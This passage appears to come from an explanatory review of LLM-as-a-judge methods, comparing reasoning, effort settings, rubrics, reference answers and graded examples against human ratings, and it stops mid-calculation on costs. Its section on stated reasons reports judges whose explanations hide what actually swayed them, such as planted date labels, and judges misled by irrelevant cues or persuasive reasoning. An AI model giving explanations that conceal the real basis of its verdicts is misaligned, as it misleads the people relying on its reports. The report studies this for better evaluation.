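The results of Wang and colleagues seem to contradict those of Chiang and Lee, whose judge did best when it analyzed the text first. The different models, tasks and numbers of runs may each explain part of this. Wang and colleagues used one piece of reasoning per verdict, while Chiang and Lee averaged 20 ratings, each based on a new analysis. If the judge is uncertain about an answer, some of those analyses will lead to a 3 and others to a 5, so the average can still reflect that uncertainty.

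Suppose, in the example with answers A and B, that each run with reasoning settles on a single score, and that scores vary between runs with the probabilities in the table. With one run per answer, A scores higher 48.5% of the time, B scores higher 25.75% of the time, and they tie the rest of the time. With 20 runs per answer, A's average is higher nearly 90% of the time. In practice, the runs might all make the same mistake, and then averaging wouldn't help.

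One result from Chiang and Lee fits this account. Lowering a model's "temperature" makes its samples more alike, so their average moves closer to the most likely score. When the temperature was lowered from 1 to 0.3, the correlation for coherence fell from 0.450 to 0.356 with the score-only prompt that included steps. When the model wrote an analysis first, the correlation fell less, from 0.635 to 0.589, perhaps because the analyses still varied enough to produce different scores.

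Single ratings are also noisy when the judge gives only a number. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected 10 ratings per answer from several judges, and at least one in five ratings differed from the judge's most common rating for that answer. But more runs help only if the scores vary with quality. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) averages 64 runs for each solution to a research-level maths problem, yet two Qwen judges still gave most solutions scores close to 10, so the scores did little to separate good solutions from bad ones.

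### Which judgments gain

Reasoning should help most when the verdict depends on several steps. To check a dose in a medical answer, a judge might have to find the patient's weight, multiply it by the dose per kilogram and compare the result with a limit. A judge that can only write "pass" or "fail" has to do all of this before writing its first token. *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) suggests that a single token is a bottleneck for such deductions and that written reasoning spreads the work over many tokens, though the paper calls this connection speculative.

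The evidence on written reasoning is mixed. When Llama 3.1 8B picked the better of two answers to a maths or coding problem, reasoning raised its accuracy from 64.6% to 78.3%. But when it scored the same answers separately, reasoning lowered its accuracy from 81.9% to 70.2%, using mean scores. The prompt may be part of the reason, because it asked for a short explanation rather than a check of each line. A small model can easily write "the solution is clear and correct" without checking anything, which can then lead it to give a high score.

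Results also conflict on deceptive answers. Bavaresco and colleagues found that reasoning helped GPT-4o, and especially Llama 3.1 70B, avoid answers designed to fool a judge. But on RewardBench's difficult chat pairs, which come partly from the same collection, GPT-4o's accuracy at picking the winner fell from 79.4% to 76.6% with reasoning. That is a drop of about 13 of 456 pairs, so it may be mostly noise, but it shows that a gain on one set of prompts may not carry over to another.

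The topic a judge is told to write about may affect its scores more than the length of its reasoning does. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), judges rated explanations of why a request was denied. Some explanations were valid, meaning that changing exactly the facts they named would get the request approved. The researchers could check this independently. The judges rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on several questions, including whether its reasons were correct, whether changing the facts it named would get the request approved, and how good it was overall.

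The researchers measured how well each rating separated valid explanations from invalid ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One judge's quality rating scored 0.94 when the judge first answered the question about changing the facts, and 0.89 when it rated quality alone. So answering a specific question with a single number improved the next rating. The question about correctness was too vague to help. The judges gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5 for correctness, and those ratings separated valid from invalid explanations only slightly better than chance.

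When rating an overall impression, such as whether a story is moving or a reply sounds natural, a judge may have no intermediate result to work out. Reasoning could even make the score worse by drawing attention to whatever is easy to put into words. The human ratings only partly support this distinction. In Chiang and Lee's experiment, analyzing before rating rather than explaining afterwards improved correlation with human ratings for factual consistency, which a judge can check against the article, and did little for fluency. But it helped most with coherence, which is closer to an impression, and lowered the correlation for relevance.

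A judge of overall quality may have a different problem, a standard that changes from one comparison to the next. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had judges compare every pair among six answers to the same question, in both orders. When a judge first wrote its own rubric for the question, its verdicts changed with the order 16.1% less often and its rankings contained 11.0% fewer contradictions. Longer reasoning helped only slightly. The study measured consistency, not agreement with experts.

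Reasoning is a poor fit for tasks that only require matching. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 whether short answers matched a reference answer. Its kappa with human annotators was 0.627, lower than that of much smaller models. Verga and colleagues suspected that it was reasoning too much and bringing in outside knowledge. When they told it not to overthink and to ignore whether the answers were actually true, its kappa rose to 0.725, but the same instruction made GPT-3.5 a much worse judge. GPT-4's gain may have come from the clearer task rather than from less reasoning, since the instruction changed both.

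### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

A judge's written explanation may leave out what changed its verdict, even though it makes the verdict look easy to check. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested this by adding false labels to pairs of answers. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the second to 1950. With the dates swapped, it chose the first answer 42% of the time. None of its explanations mentioned the dates, and they instead cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

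*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges. On factual questions, four of them never mentioned the dates. Gemma 3 27B mentioned them in 46% of its explanations and Qwen3 235B in 57%, but their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 percentage points when the dates were swapped. On creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku never mentioned the dates, and its choices shifted by 71 points. Preferring a recent answer to a factual question isn't absurd, but someone reading an explanation that left out the dates would not have known that they mattered.

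In both studies, the prompt listed the verdict before the reason, so the judges were explaining choices they had already made. The results therefore don't show how accurately the reasoning reflects what led to the verdict when the reasoning comes first. It could still be misleading, because a label in the prompt can influence the reasoning as well as the verdict.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tried to prevent this by separating the evidence from the verdict. Their judges compared two summaries of a document in three turns:

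1. The judge writes a short note on each summary for each criterion, such as accuracy or completeness, and cites passages from the document.
2. It scores each criterion using only these notes, which it can no longer edit.
3. It combines the scores into a ranking.

Misleading labels influenced the judges much less with Tapwal and colleagues' method than with a plain prompt. Ordinary criterion-by-criterion reasoning leaves more room for rationalization, because the judge can choose evidence that suits a preference it already has. The researchers measured how stable the verdicts and explanations were, so it remains unclear whether their method also brings a judge's scores closer to expert ratings.

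Developers can run a similar test on their own judge by adding an irrelevant label to one answer, moving it to the other and counting how many verdicts change. They can also check the factual claims in the judge's explanations. If a judge credits a pupil with mentioning longer days and the pupil didn't, it has misread the answer, whether or not that mistake determined the score.

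## Do reasoning models still need instructions to reason?

Reasoning models probably don't need an instruction that only says to think step by step. Developers train these models to write a long chain of reasoning before answering, so they usually reason without being told to. But they can't apply a particular expert's criteria unless the prompt states them.

### Built-in and prompted reasoning

Reasoning models learn during training to reason before they answer, whereas other models may go straight to the score unless prompted to reason first.

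| | Prompted chain of thought | Built-in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A sentence in the prompt | Training, sometimes with a "thinking mode" to switch on |
| Where the text appears | In the judge's reply | In a separate block before the reply, which the provider may hide |
| How a developer changes the amount | By rewording the prompt | Mainly through a "reasoning effort" setting |

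*Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) describes two common ways to train reasoning models. Developers can show a model worked examples of reasoning, or they can reward it for solving problems whose answers a program can check. The second method mostly uses subjects such as maths and code, so it teaches a model to work through a problem but not what a dietitian expects from dietary advice. Developers could instead reward verdicts that match experts' labels, which would give the model information about the experts' standards.

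A plain prompt doesn't stop a reasoning model from reasoning. The science teacher's plain prompt told the judge to reply with only the number, but a reasoning model can obey that and still consider what the pupil left out, because the restriction applies only to the visible reply. If the prompt asks for a list of omissions before the score, the model may just repeat what it has already worked out. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that models keep reasoning even when told not to, so an experiment's "no reasoning" condition may include some reasoning.

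Omar and colleagues' results give a rough check of how much the instruction adds. On their 12 text datasets, the chain-of-thought prompt typically raised or lowered the alpha of a panel of two people and a judge by about 0.02 for the five models from Google and OpenAI, with an average change of almost zero. For the six small models with downloadable weights, the typical change was about 0.05, with an average gain of about 0.01.

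This fits the idea that the instruction is redundant for models that already reason. However, the larger models may have less to gain, and two of the six small ones, from the Qwen3 family, can also reason internally. It's also unclear how much the Google and OpenAI models reasoned with the plain prompt. They may have reasoned a lot, which would make the instruction redundant, or hardly reasoned, in which case a moderate amount of reasoning made almost no difference on these tasks.

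An instruction can still help by specifying what the judge should examine. A reasoning model already thinks step by step, so telling it to do so adds nothing new. An instruction such as "check whether the pupil mentions longer days" helps because it gives the model information about this teacher's standard.

### Thinking mode in small judges

The strongest case for built-in reasoning comes from *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), which tested three small Qwen 3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The models' thinking mode can be switched on or off, so each model could judge the same pairs with and without it.

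The pairs came from RewardBench, and each judge saw every pair in both orders. With thinking mode off, the researchers also tried adding three, five or seven labelled pairs, a rubric, or a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In another version, they combined several verdicts from the plain prompt. This table shows the 4B model's accuracy in percent, with the computation each method needed relative to the plain prompt:

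| Method | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Maths and code | Average | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 1.00 |
| Several verdicts combined | 96.1 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 | 3.00 |
| Three examples | 92.0 | 65.5 | 90.6 | 80.7 | 82.2 | 3.74 |
| Seven examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 83.6 | 8.16 |
| Rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 1.28 |
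| Reference answer | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 1.42 |
| Thinking mode | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 | 1.82 |

Thinking mode added 10.5 points with less than twice the computation, while seven examples added 4.5 points with about eight times as much. The examples took so much computation because each contained a question and two full answers, which made the prompt roughly ten times as long. The computation figures are theoretical counts of arithmetic operations, so they don't translate directly into price or waiting time.

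The smaller models showed similar average gains, about 10 points from thinking mode and 4 from seven examples. But the 0.6B model was too weak for the difficult chat pairs even with thinking mode on, choosing the better answer in only 46.6% of them, which is worse than guessing.

The plain judge probably wrote a short explanation. Producing its output took 16% to 23% of the 4B model's computation, far more than a bare verdict would need. With thinking mode on, the output took about four to seven times as much computation. So the experiment seems to compare long, trained reasoning with a brief explanation rather than with no reasoning. That would help explain why thinking mode did so much better than the short reasoning prompts in earlier experiments, which often made small judges worse.

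Nearly all of the 4B model's gain came from difficult chat, maths and code, where a careful reader can find a mistake in one of the answers. Jayarao and colleagues found that in difficult chat, only thinking mode was right on 22.5% of pairs and only plain mode on 4.0%, compared with 2.7% and 1.8% in ordinary chat. They suggest using the faster plain mode for easy cases and thinking mode for hard ones, though a developer would need a way to tell in advance which cases are hard.

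Safety is different because the better answer depends on a policy about when a model should refuse a request, and a judge can't work out someone else's policy by thinking longer. With the 4B model, seven examples and a rubric each did better than thinking mode. With the 1.7B model, thinking mode left safety accuracy almost unchanged, at 71.7%, while seven examples raised it to 79.8% and a rubric to 84.5%. Jayarao and colleagues write that rubrics did better on safety at every size, but in their results this is true only for the two larger models. With the 0.6B model, the rubric lowered accuracy to 44.0%, compared with 48.1% in thinking mode and 58.0% with seven examples.

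The rubrics also had an unfair advantage because Jayarao and colleagues wrote a separate one for each subset of the benchmark, and in the one for dangerous requests they told the judge that refusing was correct. In normal use, the judge would have to identify dangerous requests itself. The smaller gain from examples is therefore more convincing.

Expert grading often resembles the safety pairs more than the maths pairs. A lawyer marking a memo may care about errors in its reasoning, which a thinking judge could catch, but also about which risks it should mention and how firmly it should advise. This study can't show how much thinking mode helps a judge assess risks and firmness as an expert would, because RewardBench's labels are not expert ratings. In maths and code, for instance, the labels mainly reflect which answer is correct. Jayarao and colleagues also report thinking mode only with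 the plain prompt, so it is unclear whether examples would have improved a judge that was already thinking.

Thinking mode also made the 4B judge's verdicts more stable. To test this, the researchers took a sample of 1,000 items and swapped the order of the answers or added irrelevant cues, such as a claim that 90% of people preferred one answer. They also had another model pad the worse answer with extra words.

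| What changed | Consistency without thinking | Consistency with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the answers | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Claim about majority opinion | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Claimed author, such as ChatGPT or a human expert | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| Author's demographic group | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Irrelevant personal detail | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Longer version of the worse answer | 73.9% | 83.5% |

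Despite these averages, the thinking judge was slightly less consistent than the plain one in ordinary and difficult chat when the author was named, and in ordinary chat when the author's demographic group was mentioned.

Accuracy also improved in languages other than English. On a sample from a version of the benchmark covering 23 languages, thinking mode raised the 4B model's average accuracy from 75.6% to 84.5%. The biggest gain was again in the reasoning category, at about 20 points, and ordinary chat did not improve.

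### Does more effort help?

Switching reasoning on is a bigger change than increasing the amount of reasoning. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared low reasoning effort with medium, the default, in 10 reasoning models. The judges were given the correct answers to difficult exam questions and decided whether the answers they were judging were right.

| | Default effort | Low effort |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | 18,000 | 18,000 |
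| Accuracy | 96.5% | 96.4% |
| Errors | 623 | 644 |
| Share of errors that were false passes | 69.2% | 66.9% |

On average, lower effort affected neither accuracy nor leniency. This is compatible with the results of Jayarao and colleagues, because a model on low effort still reasons. The task was also easier, because comparing an answer with a reference answer takes much less reasoning than finding an error without one. The labels treated as correct came mostly from the judges' own consensus, which could hide errors they shared.

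The effect of low effort also varied between models. Compared with the default setting, GPT-5.6 Terra's errors rose from 70 to 88 out of 1,800 verdicts, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 70 to 59. Qwen 3.8 27B became stricter. Its false passes fell from 38 to 28 and its false fails rose from 11 to 28, so its total errors rose from 49 to 56. Some of these changes are probably noise, but they are a reason to recheck a judge after changing its effort setting, even when the change is meant to save money on an easy task.

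Omar and colleagues varied reasoning effort on tasks without a reference answer, using three Gemini models and five datasets. The judges' average margin over the threshold for replacing a person rose from 0.02 with low effort to 0.04 with high effort, and high effort did better in 10 of the 15 pairings of model and dataset. If effort made no difference and the pairings were independent, high effort would still do better in at least 10 of them about 15% of the time. High effort may well help a little on average, but the benefit is too uncertain to assume for a new task.

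*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found a similar pattern in agreement among five models. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.78 in one mode and 0.79 in the other. On the 21 scenarios that the models disagreed about most, thinking raised alpha from 0.08 to 0.23, but the gain was statistically uncertain. Thinking also made three of the five models more consistent when the demographic details in a scenario changed, and made none less consistent. These results don't show whether the models came closer to human judgment, since they could all have moved toward the same mistaken judgments.

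The same setting can also produce very different amounts of reasoning. In that study, thinking mode used an average of 33 reasoning tokens per answer in Claude and 2,639 in Qwen3.5. Default effort settings also vary. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used each provider's default, which was medium for GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini, high on DeepSeek's own service, and undocumented for models run through the reseller OpenRouter. A developer comparing two judges should therefore set the effort explicitly and record how many tokens each judge used.

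### When long reasoning goes with low agreement

An LLM judge may agree least with people on the cases where it reasons most. Davidson found this pattern in content moderation (deciding which posts break a platform's rules).

The study recruited 1,854 adults in the United States and showed each of them 15 pairs of synthetic social media posts. The posts varied in their slurs, topic, author, replies and number of likes. For each pair, the person chose the post that was more likely to break a hate speech policy based on that of X. Six reasoning models then judged the same pairs. The table shows how often they chose the same post as the person, with the range across the six models:

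| Pairs | Same choice as the person |
|---|---|
| The fifth on which the model reasoned least | 75–95% |
| The fifth on which the model reasoned most | 51–63% |

On the pairs with the longest reasoning, some models barely did better than chance. This doesn't necessarily mean that the extra reasoning led them away from the right answer.

But the hard pairs can explain both the long reasoning and the low agreement. When both posts contained the same slur, people took 31% longer to decide, and the models wrote 51% to 306% more reasoning tokens. When one post was far more offensive than the other, models and people agreed on 84% to 97% of pairs.

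When people are closely divided over a pair of posts, even a perfect judge would often disagree with the one person who judged it. If 55 out of 100 people would choose post A, a judge that always picks the majority's choice would match a randomly selected person only 55% of the time. If 95 would choose A, it would match 95% of the time. Only one person judged each pair in this study, so the models can't be compared with a majority view. Davidson also didn't compare the same models with and without reasoning in this experiment. To find out whether reasoning did harm, researchers would need to test the same models in both modes on the same pairs and have several people, preferably trained moderators, judge each pair.

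Davidson suggests using the length of the reasoning to choose cases for human review. This should work better for types of cases than for individual ones. For single pairs, reasoning length correlated only weakly with the time people took (0.15 to 0.19), but when the pairs were grouped by the combination of slurs in them, the group averages correlated at 0.85 to 0.93. One unusually long chain of reasoning is therefore weak evidence that a case needs review, but if a judge regularly writes long chains about one type of answer, experts should probably check more of that type.

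### Showing the judge someone else's reasoning

Many reasoning models output their reasoning as text, which a developer can pass to the judge along with the answer. This text is separate from the judge's own reasoning. It gives the judge more to check, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested this on 500 questions from each of four collections, two factual and two mathematical. A model answered each question, and a judge then saw either the answer alone or the answer with the reasoning behind it. The judge had no reference answer and had to reply "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, with no reasoning of its own. The study used no human raters, and another language model decided which answers were right by comparing them with known correct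 ones.

The table shows results for one of the factual collections, first without the reasoning and then with it. Qwen3 8B had answered 23.2% of the questions correctly, and DeepSeek-V3.1 had answered 46.4% correctly.

| Judge | Qwen3 8B's answers: passed | Correct verdicts | DeepSeek's answers: passed | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 57.8% → 88.0% | 58.2% → 33.2% | 46.6% → 94.2% | 75.8% → 50.6% |
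| GPT-4o | 44.0% → 41.2% | 74.0% → 74.0% | 52.8% → 91.6% | 88.0% → 51.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8% → 35.4% | 63.4% → 76.2% | 46.0% → 95.8% | 80.4% → 49.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% → 18.8% | 75.8% → 84.0% | 48.8% → 69.8% | 90.0% → 55.8% |

The weak judge passed far more answers when it also received the reasoning, and most of the additional answers it passed were wrong. Two of the stronger judges used the reasoning to catch mistakes in Qwen3 8B's answers. But DeepSeek's reasoning misled all four judges. Tu and colleagues suggest that its reasoning looked plausible even when the answer was wrong.

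Showing the reasoning made the Qwen3 8B judge pass more answers. On easy school maths problems, its share of correct verdicts rose from 75.2% to 94.6%, but 94% of the answers were correct and the judge now passed 99%, so passing everything would have worked almost as well. On a set of harder maths problems with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, its pass rate rose from 70.7% to 92.1%, but its share of correct verdicts fell from 67.9% to 57.9%.

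Tu and colleagues also inserted four true but irrelevant sentences, such as one about the Earth's orbit, at the start of the reasoning, leaving the answers unchanged. The share of responses that GPT-4o passed fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, and DeepSeek's fell from 24.4% to 1.0%. Putting the same sentences at the end had less effect on GPT-4o, which passed 39.2%. The judges' verdicts depended on both how well the reasoning read and whether the answer was right.

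A judge that does its own reasoning might be less easily misled by a persuasive explanation, but this study didn't test that. Until someone does, it seems safer to remove the answerer's reasoning before judging, unless that reasoning is part of the work being graded.

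## Do examples and reasoning help once there is a rubric or reference answer?

Examples and reasoning often add less once the judge has a good rubric or reference answer, because it already contains some of the same information. For instance, if the science teacher's rubric includes a one-point deduction for leaving out longer days, the judge no longer needs a graded example to learn that rule.

A reference answer overlaps more with reasoning, because the judge can compare the pupil's explanation with it instead of first working out why summer is warmer. A developer therefore can't estimate the combined gain by summing the gains from separate experiments on each addition.

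### Removing the criteria and the reference answer

Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, removed each of these in turn. They used BIGGEN-Bench, a collection of nine kinds of open-ended task, such as tool use and reasoning, with hand-written grading criteria. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B scored answers from three older models from 1 to 5. The full prompt contained a reference answer worth a 5, the quality to assess, and a description of each score. The judges wrote feedback before each score, and the researchers averaged five scores per answer. The table shows the correlation with human scores:

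| In the prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.666 | 0.641 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| Reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 |

The gains from the criteria and the reference answer overlap. For GPT-4o, the criteria alone added 0.151 to the correlation and the reference answer alone added 0.104, a sum of 0.255, but together they added only 0.179. For Llama, the separate gains summed to 0.444, but the joint gain was 0.295.

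The criteria may look somewhat more useful than they are, because the prompt without them came from MT-Bench and told the judge to consider general qualities such as depth and creativity, which could have distracted it from what people were scoring. The reference answer is also a kind of graded example, since the prompt presents it as a 5 for the same question. The benefit of including it fits the results from search engine evaluation, where examples from the same query helped a lot.

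Yamauchi and colleagues found that describing only the scores 1 and 5 worked about as well as describing all five, and they suggest that descriptions of the middle scores may be unnecessary. But they compared the judges with people only by correlation, so someone who needs exact scores should test this before removing those descriptions.

### Reasoning with and without criteria

The researchers also had GPT-4o give its scores without feedback. This table shows its correlation with human scores, without feedback and then with feedback first:

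| In the prompt | Average of five scores | One score |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.664 → 0.666 | 0.636 → 0.635 |
| Criteria only | 0.641 → 0.638 | 0.612 → 0.614 |
| Reference answer only | 0.570 → 0.591 | 0.507 → 0.571 |
| Neither | 0.422 → 0.487 | 0.378 → 0.466 |

Reasoning made practically no difference when the prompt contained criteria. It helped when the prompt had none, perhaps because a judge that writes feedback has to come up with its own criteria. Any such criteria were a poor substitute for the real ones, since reasoning without criteria or a reference answer reached only 0.487, while criteria without reasoning reached 0.641. Averaging five scores also reduced the benefit of reasoning, so an experiment that uses single scores can overstate its value to a developer who averages.

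A weaker judge may still need to reason even when it has detailed grading materials. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) tested two Gemini models on computer science exams, changing one part of the prompt at a time. The table shows the average error in exam points, compared with human graders:

| Change to the full prompt | Gemini Flash-Lite, about 570 exams | Gemini 3 Flash, about 100 exams |
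|---|---|---|
| None | 3.34 | 1.23 |
| Thinking mode on | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| No reference solution | 4.13 | 1.63 |
| No grading guidelines | 3.34 | 1.60 |
| No rubric breakdown | 3.22 | 1.25 |

Thinking mode cut Flash-Lite's error by more than a third but didn't help the stronger model, whose small increase in error could easily be noise. Much of Flash-Lite's gain came from removing a constant offset. On average, it graded 1.78 points too strictly without thinking mode and 0.15 points too strictly with it. The correlations that Yamauchi and colleagues report would not show such an improvement, which may be one reason the two studies seem to disagree.

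Removing the reference solution worsened both models' grading the most. It also turned Flash-Lite from a strict grader into a lenient one, with scores 3.30 points too high on average. A judge without the correct solution probably gives credit to wrong ones that look reasonable.

### Steadier scores can still be wrong

Detailed instructions can also make a judge less sensitive to trivial changes in its prompt. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, measured this with a method from educational testing. Item response theory normally estimates a pupil's ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty. Here, the piece of work takes the place of the pupil, and different versions of the judge's prompt take the place of the questions. The model is

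P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

where θ is the estimated quality of the work, βₖ is the quality at which the judge has an even chance of giving at least a k, and α is how sharply its scores respond to quality. Each item keeps the same θ under every version of the prompt, while α and β can change.

Choi and colleagues made three altered versions of each prompt, with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. For each version, they measured how much θ varied among items with the same score. They divided the standard deviation of that figure across versions by its mean. A result of 0 means the changes had no effect by this measure, and they treat anything up to 0.10 as acceptable.

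Seven judges rated replies from Topical-Chat on five qualities. The first prompt defined each quality in a sentence, the second used several sentences, and the third also asked for reasoning. This table averages the instability over the five qualities:

| Judge | Short definitions | Detailed definitions | Detailed, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
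| Qwen3 235B | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | – | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o-mini | – | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Llama 4 Scout | – | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Cells are blank where the paper's main table and appendix assign the same figures to different models. Detailed definitions made all three of the other judges steadier. Choi and colleagues write that reasoning brought further improvement, but their figures show this for only four of the seven judges, and GPT-4o-mini became much less steady. Reasoning may also not have been the only change, because the reasoning prompt, as printed, asks for three of the qualities on a scale of 1 to 5, while the output format in the other prompts has 1 to 3.

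As with GPT-4 on MT-Bench, steadier scores are not necessarily closer to human ratings. Choi and colleagues didn't check whether the detailed prompts brought them closer. With the short prompt, the judges' scores correlated only 0.21 to 0.30 with human ratings of coherence.

The experiments of Yamauchi and colleagues show how far the two can diverge. Without criteria or a reference answer, GPT-4o's correlation with people fell from 0.666 to 0.487, but the alpha among its own five scores hardly moved, from 0.908 to 0.896. They also used EvalBiasBench, which pairs correct answers with flawed ones that exploit common biases of LLM judges. There they measured only the alpha among each judge's five scores:

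| In the prompt | GPT-4o, score only | GPT-4o, feedback first | Llama, feedback first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.855 | 0.865 | 0.768 |
| Criteria only | 0.647 | 0.869 | 0.787 |
| Reference answer only | 0.856 | 0.839 | 0.725 |
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.811 | 0.753 |

GPT-4o's scores were steady when it had either a reference answer or a chance to reason, and much less steady when it had neither.

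Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested five more recent judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, against human labels. They split each rubric into small clauses, found the ones the judges disagreed on most, and had a language model rewrite them. Twelve of the 23 rewritten clauses also included examples of passing and failing work. On SummEval, agreement among the judges (alpha) rose by 0.069, while their rank correlation with expert ratings changed by −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and Topical-Chat, neither measure clearly improved.

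The examples in that experiment came from cases where all five judges had already agreed, not from expert verdicts. The judges could therefore learn a shared reading of the rubric from them, but not how the experts read it.

A shared reference answer can also make LLM judges agree with each other more than experts do. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three LLM judges marking Thai bar-exam essays reached an alpha of 0.77 with the official answer and 0.47 without it. The human examiners, who had the official answer throughout, reached 0.36.

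### Graded examples alongside a rubric

Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of rubric research, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, that representative examples improve agreement between people and LLM judges, while excessive complexity reduces it. Their source is *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026), whose experiments support the point about examples better than the one about complexity.

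GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B scored three sets of school essays on four or five qualities, such as organization and word choice. The judges scored all the qualities in one request, or each in a separate request. A third prompt kept the separate requests and added background information and three graded essays (one good, one average and one poor). The table shows Kendall's τ, which measures how often judge and human put two essays in the same order, averaged over the qualities:

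| Judge and essay set | One request | Separate requests | Separate, with context and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, set 1 | 0.439 | 0.449 | 0.535 |
| GPT-4o, set 4 | 0.655 | 0.658 | 0.675 |
| GPT-4o, set 6 | 0.582 | 0.575 | 0.620 |
| Llama, set 1 | 0.520 | 0.539 | 0.520 |
| Llama, set 4 | 0.643 | 0.671 | 0.668 |
| Llama, set 6 | 0.573 | 0.613 | 0.625 |

The context and examples helped GPT-4o on every set, most on the sets where it had been weakest. Llama gained more from separate requests. Because the context and examples were added together, the experiment can't show how much of GPT-4o's gain came from the examples.

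Huynh and colleagues ran a cleaner test in a second task, where three experts rated how well 250 model outputs followed instructions. Adding three examples to a simple rubric for an overall score raised τ from 0.536 to 0.585 for GPT-4o and from 0.470 to 0.578 for Llama, but neither gain was statistically significant. When the judges instead answered yes-or-no questions about each requirement, one per request, adding examples changed τ little, from 0.464 to 0.471 for GPT-4o and from 0.445 to 0.426 for Llama. The questions already covered what to check, and the examples came from other instructions with different questions.

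The researchers inferred the effect of rubric complexity from the essays, without varying complexity on its own. For an overall score on set 1, the judge has to weigh many things at once, and GPT-4o agreed with people less on that score (0.437) than on four of the five separate qualities. On sets 4 and 6, which have simpler overall rubrics, agreement on the overall score was mostly higher. But Llama agreed with people more when using the complex rubric (0.576) than on any separate quality in set 1. The overall and separate scores also came from different human ratings, so complexity is only one possible explanation.

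Other essay experiments suggest that examples can matter more than a detailed rubric. In *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026), removing three graded examples while keeping the detailed rubric lowered quadratic weighted kappa from 0.663 to 0.503 on one set of essays. *Learning to Grade Efficiently* (2026) kept the examples but removed the detailed descriptions of the criteria for essays from IELTS, an English language test, and kappa rose from 0.485 to 0.566. The official descriptions may have been too abstract to help a judge that already had real essays scored by examiners.

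Rubrics can also make judging worse if a language model writes them badly. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which simple model-written rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 55.6% to 42.9%. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found that agreement with people fell when a model expanded human-written criteria, but rose by 2% to 4% when each criterion included a few brief illustrations. These illustrations show what a criterion means without including a whole graded answer.

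### What each addition can contribute

| Addition | What it can supply that the others may not | Experiments that changed it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | A rule for cases that no example covers | Yamauchi and colleagues; *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*; *Learning to Grade Efficiently* |
| Reference answer | Correct content that the judge may not know | Yamauchi and colleagues; *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*; the Thai bar-exam study, for agreement among judges only |
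| Graded examples | How experts apply a rule, including trade-offs they haven't written down | Huynh and colleagues, for overall scores on instruction following; *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* |
| Reasoning | Work on the particular item, such as checking each step | Yamauchi and colleagues, for GPT-4o; *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* |

None of these experiments tested every combination of the four additions. Removing one at a time can make overlapping additions look unnecessary. When Yamauchi and colleagues removed the reference answer from GPT-4o's full prompt, the correlation fell by only 0.028, and removing the criteria lowered it by 0.075. Removing both lowered it by 0.179, compared with about 0.10 for the two separate drops added together.

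## What do longer prompts and longer outputs cost?

Rubrics, reference answers and graded examples make the prompt longer, while reasoning makes the output longer. Providers charge for both by the token, and an output token usually costs at least five times as much as an input token. The cost of one judgment is

cost = input price × (instructions + examples + item) + output price × (reasoning + verdict)

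where the terms in brackets are numbers of tokens. Suppose the instructions take 800 tokens, the item 1,200 and the verdict 20. A developer could add five graded examples of 1,200 tokens each, 400 tokens of reasoning, or both. If output costs five times as much as input, one judgment costs as much as this many input tokens:

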